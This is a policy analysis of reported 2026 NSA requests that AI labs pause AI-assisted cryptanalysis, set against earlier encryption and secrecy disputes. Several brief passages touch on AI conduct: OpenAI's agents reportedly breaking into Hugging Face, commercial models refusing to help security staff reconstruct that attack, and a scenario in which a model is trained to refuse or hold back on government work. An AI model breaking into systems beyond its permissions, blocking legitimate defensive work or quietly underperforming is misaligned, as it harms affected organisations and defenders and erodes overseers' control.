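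Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the findings break any cipher or only weaken the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Without that information, rumours spread, including claims that the whole banking system was about to become vulnerable, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

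### What anonymous sources say about the pauses

None of these official statements mentions a pause. On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to cryptographic breakthroughs. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such work. The agency also asked them to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

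A few days later, Reuters reported that Google had also paused its research, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two sources said that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused at the NSA's request, and that Google's research had almost stopped in November. Only one source dated Anthropic's pause to October. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement.

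The pauses may have been narrower than they sound. Anthropic published its lattice papers during its reported pause, so either it had finished that work earlier or the pause did not cover all research on ciphers. Axios also reported that it was unclear whether every lab had complied (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*).

According to VandeHei, private talks had been under way since the summer. The labs told the NSA and a federal AI-testing office that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This account is more alarming than anything in the joint statement, but the two are consistent because a threat can be serious without being immediate.

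VandeHei also reported that the government's reviews of AI models go well beyond cryptography. He said the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but approved of how officials handled the encryption problem. He did not name the models or give a number. Some may be publicly known cases, such as the two that Anthropic switched off in June. If there are others, the voluntary review that President Trump set up in June has been much less voluntary than its published terms suggest.

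### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources said the NSA had shared draft rules with AI companies. They described three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI models to find weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-assisted codebreaking.

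The labs already do much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic are restricting what their models will do for customers, and they reported their private findings to the government before telling the public. Making these practices mandatory would repeat what President Biden did in 2023, when he made the labs' voluntary safety reports compulsory. The clearances would be a larger change. The government often requires them of contractors who do secret work for it, but according to Reuters it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

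Reuters could not find out whether the government intends the measures as formal requirements, whom they would cover, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them. A rule for three companies would affect a few research teams, but a rule for everyone who uses AI to study ciphers could reach most university cryptographers.

The legal basis is just as unclear. The Commerce Department could use export law to stop a lab from sharing controlled technology with its foreign staff, but that would not justify requiring clearances for Americans. A secrecy order covers only inventions in patent applications. The Defense Production Act might let the government demand information about findings, but it would not obviously let the government ban the research. Limits on what a model may tell customers about ciphers would also raise the free-speech objections that Daniel Bernstein made to the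 licensing rules of the 1990s. The NSA could avoid these problems, at least for a while, by continuing to make requests.

### The case for a pause

Replacing encryption takes years. The NSA warned that some devices have cryptography built into hardware that their owners may be unable to update. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys on their most important systems and until 2031 to replace the signatures.

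Adversaries are also collecting encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later. Suppose an organisation needs $y$ years to change its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for $x$ years after it sends them. The last message under the old cipher goes out after $y$ years, so everything stays safe only if the first working attack arrives after $z$ years, where

$$z \ge x + y.$$

An organisation that needs four years to switch and ten years of secrecy is therefore safe only if nobody has a working attack for fourteen years. Upgrading faster reduces $y$, and a pause is an attempt to increase $z$.

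A pause also leaves less for spies to steal from the labs, which are largely responsible for their own security. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might take the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Chinese researchers might eventually find the same weaknesses themselves, but copying an unfinished attack would be quicker.

On a podcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appealed to democratic authority. He called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how to handle it. Ammon News' *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* quotes a longer passage in which he listed decisions including how to verify the algorithms and "who sees what, when". Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, reports that he expected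 this to require "a new level of closeness" between the government and the companies.

Elected governments do have a better claim than company executives to decide how much risk the public should bear from broken encryption. But Altman's company had negotiated a model's release with the same administration a few months earlier and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. His argument also better supports a decision by accountable officials under public rules than a private request from an intelligence agency.

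### The case against

A pause delays the first attack only if nobody outside the pause finds one. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so a third company with a comparable model could probably find some too.

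One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two-thirds of that lead, but the comparison exaggerates the loss because the lead is in general abilities, which the labs kept improving. An American lab that resumed its work on ciphers would have a better model than it had in October. Defenders would still have lost two months in which they could have found other weaknesses.

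Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers. She supported delaying the disclosure of discoveries when people needed time to repair deployed systems. But she opposed slowing legitimate research, because people can trust a cipher only after experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this principle was standard in the field long before the company existed.

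OpenAI and Anthropic cited her article in their joint statement and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Johnson read this as an argument against restricting their research. The labs were apparently complying with the NSA's request while telling the public why such a request might fail, without mentioning that the NSA had made one.

Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro argued that limits on the search for flaws could leave American consumers, companies and the government more exposed to attack. HAWK is a good example of how that search helps, because Mythos found its weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme, when it was still easy to abandon. The government is now urging everyone to move quickly to newer standards, and a broad pause would stop some of the most capable codebreaking systems from testing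 those standards while organisations can still change their plans.

Foreign researchers have their own objection, because classification might bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work, a source told Reuters. American AI companies recruit experts worldwide, so under the draft rules they would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. Such a restriction would exclude some of the people best able to check whether a model's attack works, and Anthropic had found in July that checking attacks took longer than discovering them.

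The government has a strong case for keeping a specific flaw secret while people still use the cipher, and none of these critics asked the labs to publish such a flaw immediately. Its case for stopping the search for flaws is weaker and depends on how soon rivals could do the same work. But critics have said little about the risk that an adversary could steal and use even careful American research. Better security at the labs would reduce that risk without stopping the research.

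### Comparison with the review of 1981

The NSA last made a comparable arrangement with outside researchers in 1981, when it began reviewing academic papers on cryptography before publication.

| | Review of 1981 | Requests and draft rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms | A study group that included academics | The NSA, in private contact with the labs |
| What it restrains | Publication of finished papers | Research, and customers' use of AI models |
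| Who takes part | Authors who choose to | Three companies so far; wider scope unknown |
| When the NSA sees results | At the same time as the journal | Before others, under the draft rules |
| Security clearances | None | Required for sensitive work, under the draft rules |
| Reasons and appeal | Reasons where feasible; an advisory committee of five | No procedure reported |

A researcher in 1981 had already done the work and could publish it whatever the NSA advised. A lab that pauses never makes the discovery, so nobody can later judge whether the delay was worthwhile. The study group also published its plan, including a dissent by George Davida, so other researchers could decide whether they agreed, whereas in 2026 cryptographers learned about the request from newspapers.

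Both arrangements began as requests, and no one has reported that the NSA threatened a lab in 2026. The public evidence therefore suggests that the labs paused because they were persuaded. But a lab had much more to lose by refusing than a mathematics professor did in 1981. Any lab that considered refusing would have remembered the June export order and the officials who later spoke of using such controls to keep companies in line.

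Davida feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. That did not happen in the 1980s, but in 2026 the NSA was circulating draft rules within about two months of the first reported pause.

The academics of 1981 had to take the danger largely on trust. In 2026 the labs made the discoveries themselves and could judge much of the danger without official help, but other cryptographers have to trust both the labs and the NSA. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* that some of these cryptographers had set up a new body in late November. Matishak and Martin reported that Anthropic also showed its lattice results to a group of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. No report describes outside experts who can help settle disagreements between the labs and the NSA, as the 1981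 committee could.

The NSA has also gained early warning of breakthroughs, which the 1981 review could not guarantee. In 2026 the labs reported theirs to the government weeks or months before the public heard of them. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so early notice could help it exploit a weakness as well as repair one. It has publicly called for vulnerable encryption to be replaced, which suggests that it is not trying to preserve these particular weaknesses for its own use. But a first-look rule would also apply to later discoveries, and the reported draft sets no limit on how long the agency could keep a discovery secret from the people who depend on the cipher.

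## What the cases share and where frontier AI differs

The NSA's draft rules on AI codebreaking are the latest of nine attempts to control technology that people outside government had developed or sold.

| Case | Lever | Target | Response | Immediate result | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University research, 1975–87 | Secrecy orders, grant terms, threat of export law | Academics and small inventors | Publication, protest, voluntary review | Papers appeared; officials withdrew the contested orders | An open field; the NSA saw many papers early for about a decade |
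| IBM and DES, 1970s | Advice on a federal standard | IBM | Private bargain | A 56-bit key and stronger tables | A standard that lasted over 20 years and outlived its key length |
| Export controls, 1990–2000 | Licences, a criminal investigation | Software firms, Phil Zimmermann | Bargains, lobbying, publication, work abroad | 40-bit keys in mass-market software | Officials dropped most limits; weak modes survived until 2015 |
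| Clipper, 1990s | Standards, purchasing, easier exports | AT&T and telephone buyers | AT&T complied; Matt Blaze published a flaw | AT&T withdrew its DES telephone | Few buyers; the government gave up on escrow |
| Lawsuits over code, 1995–2003 | Licences to publish | Three individuals | Litigation | Conflicting rulings | Freedom to publish source code, mostly through new rules |
| Covert and compelled access after 2000 | Payment, influence on standards, secret orders | NIST, RSA, Yahoo, Lavabit, Apple | Trust, litigation, closure, redesign | A weak standard; Yahoo gave in; Apple did not | Stronger phones; an open dispute in Britain |
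| Reports and export orders for AI, 2023–26 | Defense Production Act, export letter | Frontier labs, mainly Anthropic | Compliance and negotiation | Two models off the market for 18 days | Earlier government access; no ruling on the export claim |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Supply-chain risk designations | Anthropic | Refusal and litigation | Lost government business | Split rulings; a request for rehearing is pending |
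| Cryptography pause, 2026 | Request from the NSA | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Reported compliance | Some research stopped | Draft rules |

In the encryption cases, officials usually gained more at first than they could keep. The AI cases are too recent for a fair comparison.

### What each response achieved

Publication achieved the most for the least money. Once Martin Hellman had given his talk, or someone had posted PGP to Usenet, officials could not withdraw the material. But authors bore the risk personally. Hellman's students let him speak for them for that reason, and Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, spent three years under investigation.

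Moving work abroad also put code beyond the reach of US export controls. This suited OpenBSD, whose volunteers needed little more than computers and an internet connection, much better than it suited a company with American engineers and offices.

Apple needed no one's permission to redesign the iPhone to protect its customers, and a lab could try something similar by training a model to refuse certain work instead of relying on a contract. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab engineer jhallard imagines the Pentagon receiving such a model and finding the refusals built into its weights. The Pentagon would then have to demand a model that did not exist, much as the FBI had to demand new software from Apple. But the Pentagon already argues that Anthropic might train Claude to hold back, and an appeals court found that fear reasonable. A lab that deliberately trained a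 model this way would strengthen the case for its own exclusion, unless it told the customer exactly what the model would refuse.

Technical criticism worked when buyers could act on it. Blaze's forgery discredited a product few people wanted anyway. The 2007 warning about Dual EC was just as clear but had little effect, because most people who relied on RSA's toolkit did not know which random-number generator it used.

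Lawsuits were slow, and officials could change the rules before a judge reached the main question. But Anthropic's suit revealed the Pentagon's internal memorandum and e-mails, which the public would probably not have seen otherwise.

Companies lobbying together helped bring about the largest changes, although no bill they backed in the 1990s became law. They succeeded again after the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. The definition was so broad that it covered the tools security firms use to test their customers' networks. Researchers and industry objected together, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule, according to the *Foreign Policy In Focus* article. That coalition formed easily because the badly drafted rule threatened nearly everyone in the business, whereas an order that names one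 AI lab gives its competitors much less reason to help.

In private bargains, companies usually gained something definite by accepting weaker security for their customers. IBM got a federal standard, and software firms got quick approval for 40-bit products. AT&T did worst, because it replaced a working product with one that hardly anyone bought. The voluntary review of academic papers did less harm than any of these deals, since authors could ignore the NSA's advice or stop sending papers.

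Quiet compliance is the hardest response to judge because successful cases stay hidden. RSA's arrangement with the NSA became public only after Edward Snowden's leaks. A company that says nothing avoids a fight with the government but gives up the help of customers, courts and competitors, who cannot object to what they do not know about.

### Copying a model and building one

Encryption was hard to control partly because a cipher could fit on a few printed pages and run on an ordinary computer. Model weights are far larger, but they are also easy to copy. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. An internet connection that carries a billion bits a second would transmit the whole file in

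$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four and a half hours. The *Foreign Policy In Focus* article exaggerates in saying that a model can cross a border in seconds, but four hours is still far too quick for customs officers to be of any use. The thief would then need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, and many more to serve a large number of customers.

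The article argues that export controls can work on chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, but not on models. This is right about a model that someone has already leaked or published, but less convincing about a new one, because training it takes a great many of those chips.

Ownership of the chips is highly concentrated. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

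Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, or about one million H100s on the same figures. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

In the 1990s officials faced more than a thousand encryption products, many of them foreign. In 2026 they could reach most of frontier AI by contacting five labs, or the five companies that own most of the chips. Controlling only the labs would leave a gap. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Another company with enough money and the right people could rent some of the rest.

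### Foreign substitutes

Foreign substitutes for American AI models exist, but they arrive late. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the test:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index. Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, in another Epoch AI comparison.
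- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap on such tasks at six to seven months.

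AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later joint British and American test supports that caution. In that test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model at exploiting software flaws but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

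If an American model is several months ahead of foreign ones, a short restriction has some value, because keeping the model from attackers for a few weeks can give defenders time to repair their systems. A restriction that outlasts that lead mostly hurts the American company and its customers. The encryption controls lasted for years after anyone with some technical skill could get a strong foreign program.

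Restrictions can also push defenders towards foreign models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security staff asked commercial models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked this. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, Weeraman reports. Attackers can use open-weight models too. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model didn't get as far.

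### Access that one letter can end

The June order worked because Fable, unlike PGP, ran on central servers rather than on its users' computers. A sponsored post for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, calls this the main difference from the encryption dispute. In that dispute, officials argued about whether a product could leave the country, whereas now they can have access withdrawn entirely.

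Published weights are more like PGP. Weeraman welcomes the fact that no export letter can recall them. AISI describes the same fact as a danger, because a developer who has published a model can no longer watch for misuse, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. Both are right, which makes policy difficult. The American labs that monitor their models most closely are also the easiest for the government to shut down, but the government has very little control over a model that a Chinese company has already released.

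Anthropic had no quick way to pick out foreign users in June, but according to the ISACA post, it changed its privacy terms a few days later so that it could ask users for identification. The post does not establish that the order caused the change. If labs start checking nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners. That would be fairer to American customers, but the people most able to complain to Congress would no longer be affected.

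### Dependence on Washington and on one another

The university cryptographers needed grants and IBM needed export licences, but neither needed large supplies of electricity. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists what frontier labs want from the government: chips, power, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. An official who wanted to press a lab could delay any of these without mentioning the real dispute. Jhallard describes how the government might press chip suppliers to change delivery schedules, or grid operators to favour a more cooperative competitor.

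Labs are also vulnerable through the companies that host them, whereas software firms in the 1990s did not have to run their products on a competitor's machines. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their computing power, and Anthropic gets most of its share from Google and Amazon. Amazon, whose jailbreak report led to the June order, is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, as Masnick (2026) pointed out. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, since they can see how customers use a model and can contact senior officials directly.

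Government contracts divide the labs further. *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes classified work as a lucrative and dependable market that the labs compete for. If one lab refuses the government's terms, another can take its place. Several defence contractors had begun switching to other suppliers before Anthropic filed its lawsuits, according to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

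The government also depends on the labs in a way it did not depend on IBM. In the 1970s the NSA knew more about ciphers than anyone outside it. The agency did not build today's leading AI models, though VandeHei reports that it is still the only part of the federal government with the skill and staff to test them properly. Much of a lab's knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Jhallard therefore predicts that if the government took over a lab, the lab's best people would leave and its models would fall behind.

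jhallard's story is a thought experiment, and events have tested only the milder part of it. Anthropic continued to release leading models after the Pentagon tried to exclude it, but nobody had made its researchers retrain a model against their principles, which is what starts the departures in the story. The threat of resignations may protect a lab from a takeover, but it does little against a delayed licence or a lost contract, because the researchers can keep working much as before.

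### Divided allies and worried researchers

Commercial interests and civil liberties mostly aligned in the 1990s, because software companies wanted to sell strong encryption and privacy groups wanted people to have it.

The alliance is much weaker in AI. Civil-liberties groups have argued for a right to publish model weights, whereas most of the leading American labs sell access to weights they keep secret. Masnick noted that some investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when President Trump restricted two of them. The Pentagon dispute brought Anthropic more allies, who defended a supplier's right to refuse and to speak. Many more people have a stake in those rights than in Anthropic's right to sell Fable.

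Researchers' own views may matter even more. Most cryptographers of the 1970s thought weak public encryption was the greater danger and that their work would reduce it, but many people who build frontier models believe their work could be catastrophic. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of what it could do. The Cairo Review argues that a lab that withholds such a model has already accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some models are too consequential to release like ordinary products.

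That goes too far if it means the lab must accept whatever officials do next. A company can believe a model is dangerous and still object to a 90-minute deadline or an unexplained letter. But it can no longer use the cryptographers' simplest argument, that publication makes everyone safer. It has to argue about evidence and procedure. Those arguments are harder to explain to the public, and officials can more easily postpone them in an emergency.

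### Atomic secrets and telegrams

People who distrust state control have an obvious reason to cite encryption, because the controls on it mostly failed. In two other American cases, the state kept control for decades.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. By 1940, however, American physicists were sending sensitive papers to a committee of fellow scientists, which arranged to hold them back. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made weapons information secret and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear materials. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

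The government controlled materials much better than ideas. Spies helped the Soviet Union build a bomb by 1949, but making the fissile material still required enormous plants that private citizens could not build. The physicists had also accepted secrecy before any law required it, and the government was almost the only customer.

Training a frontier model, like atomic work, requires large, visible and expensive installations. But someone who steals a trained model's weights can copy them without limit, which is impossible with stolen enriched uranium. AI chips also have millions of ordinary users, so a state monopoly on them would do far more economic damage than the monopoly on uranium did.

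The telegraph companies are a closer comparison for firms that run a service. During the Second World War, American censors had access to international telegrams. When the war ended in 1945, Army codebreakers asked the three main companies to keep supplying copies. Executives worried that this was illegal, and in 1947 they obtained an assurance from the defence secretary, James Forrestal, that the Truman administration would not prosecute them. The companies cooperated with the Army and later the NSA until 1975, when congressional investigators were close to uncovering the arrangement.

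This arrangement avoided nearly everything that defeated the encryption controls. It involved only three companies, required no change to the product, and gave customers no sign of it. A few employees handed over the messages, so there was no flaw for a researcher to find and no rule for anyone to challenge in court. The companies had asked for a law that made their cooperation legal, but they never got one.

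Several of those conditions exist in AI. A few labs run their models on central servers, they already deal with the NSA in private, and their customers cannot see what either side has agreed. The labs do have more outspoken employees than the telegraph companies did, and the press watches them much more closely. These are useful protections, but reporters took several months to learn about the 2026 reviews.

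### Cooperate early or resist early

A lab that studied these cases could reasonably conclude that it should cooperate early. If a technology matters enough to national security, the state will eventually demand some control over it, and a company that is already cooperating can influence the terms. The Cairo Review predicts that control will grow in stages, from reports and testing to permission for some uses and then a place for labs in classified work, with outright nationalisation only after a crisis. IBM is the best precedent for cooperating early, since it kept eight of the sixteen key bits that the NSA wanted to remove and its cipher became the federal standard.

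Anthropic's experience is evidence against relying on goodwill. The company had let government partners test its models for nearly two years and worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order. The export letter arrived three days after the company released Fable. Cooperation may have helped Anthropic recover the models quickly, but it did not prevent the export order.

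The opposite conclusion is that a lab should resist early, because each concession becomes the starting point for the next demand. The telegraph companies did in peacetime what they had agreed to do in wartime. The safety tests that frontier labs promised the White House in 2023 became a reporting duty within months. According to the Cairo Review, several executives told reporters in 2026 that they now felt obliged to give officials early access to new models and consult them continually before a release, although the published scheme was voluntary.

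Early resistance has sometimes failed, as Yahoo's did, and the voluntary review of cryptography papers was a concession that never became law. The terms a company accepts therefore matter more than how soon it accepts them. Submitting a paper for review leaves nothing that a later official can use, but a key database, a nationality check or a permanent channel to an intelligence agency stays in place for officials who may have different aims. A lab that wants to cooperate without giving up too much could publish the terms, set an end date, and avoid building anything it would not want a hostile administration to inherit.

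Punishing a company also affects its competitors. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would signal to the industry that "responsibility is a liability". Labs might respond by keeping their limits vague or not setting any, which would make it harder for the government and the public to learn what their models should not do.

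There is little public evidence that lab leaders or their advisers have taken either lesson from the encryption dispute. Nvidia cited Clipper when it argued against kill switches, but it is a chipmaker, not a leading lab. Anthropic has asked for a clear law that applies equally to every developer, which would address many of the complaints about the old licensing system, but its June statements do not mention that history. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, looked to nuclear history instead and suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Among researchers, Leung (2019) made a case for studying such precedents in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, arguing that strategic technologies follow a recognisable political pattern that people can use to make predictions about AI.

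Government officials have been more explicit, and Emil Michael has cited the encryption controls as a precedent. An article in the National Law Review describes how the Pentagon might have learned from earlier disputes. Google staff's protests against Project Maven, a military AI programme, showed that voluntary cooperation was unreliable, and the San Bernardino case showed that lawsuits were slow. Threatening Anthropic with the Defense Production Act avoided both problems. This account makes executive pressure look newer than it is, since export licensing worked in much the same way in the 1990s, as Michael evidently remembered.
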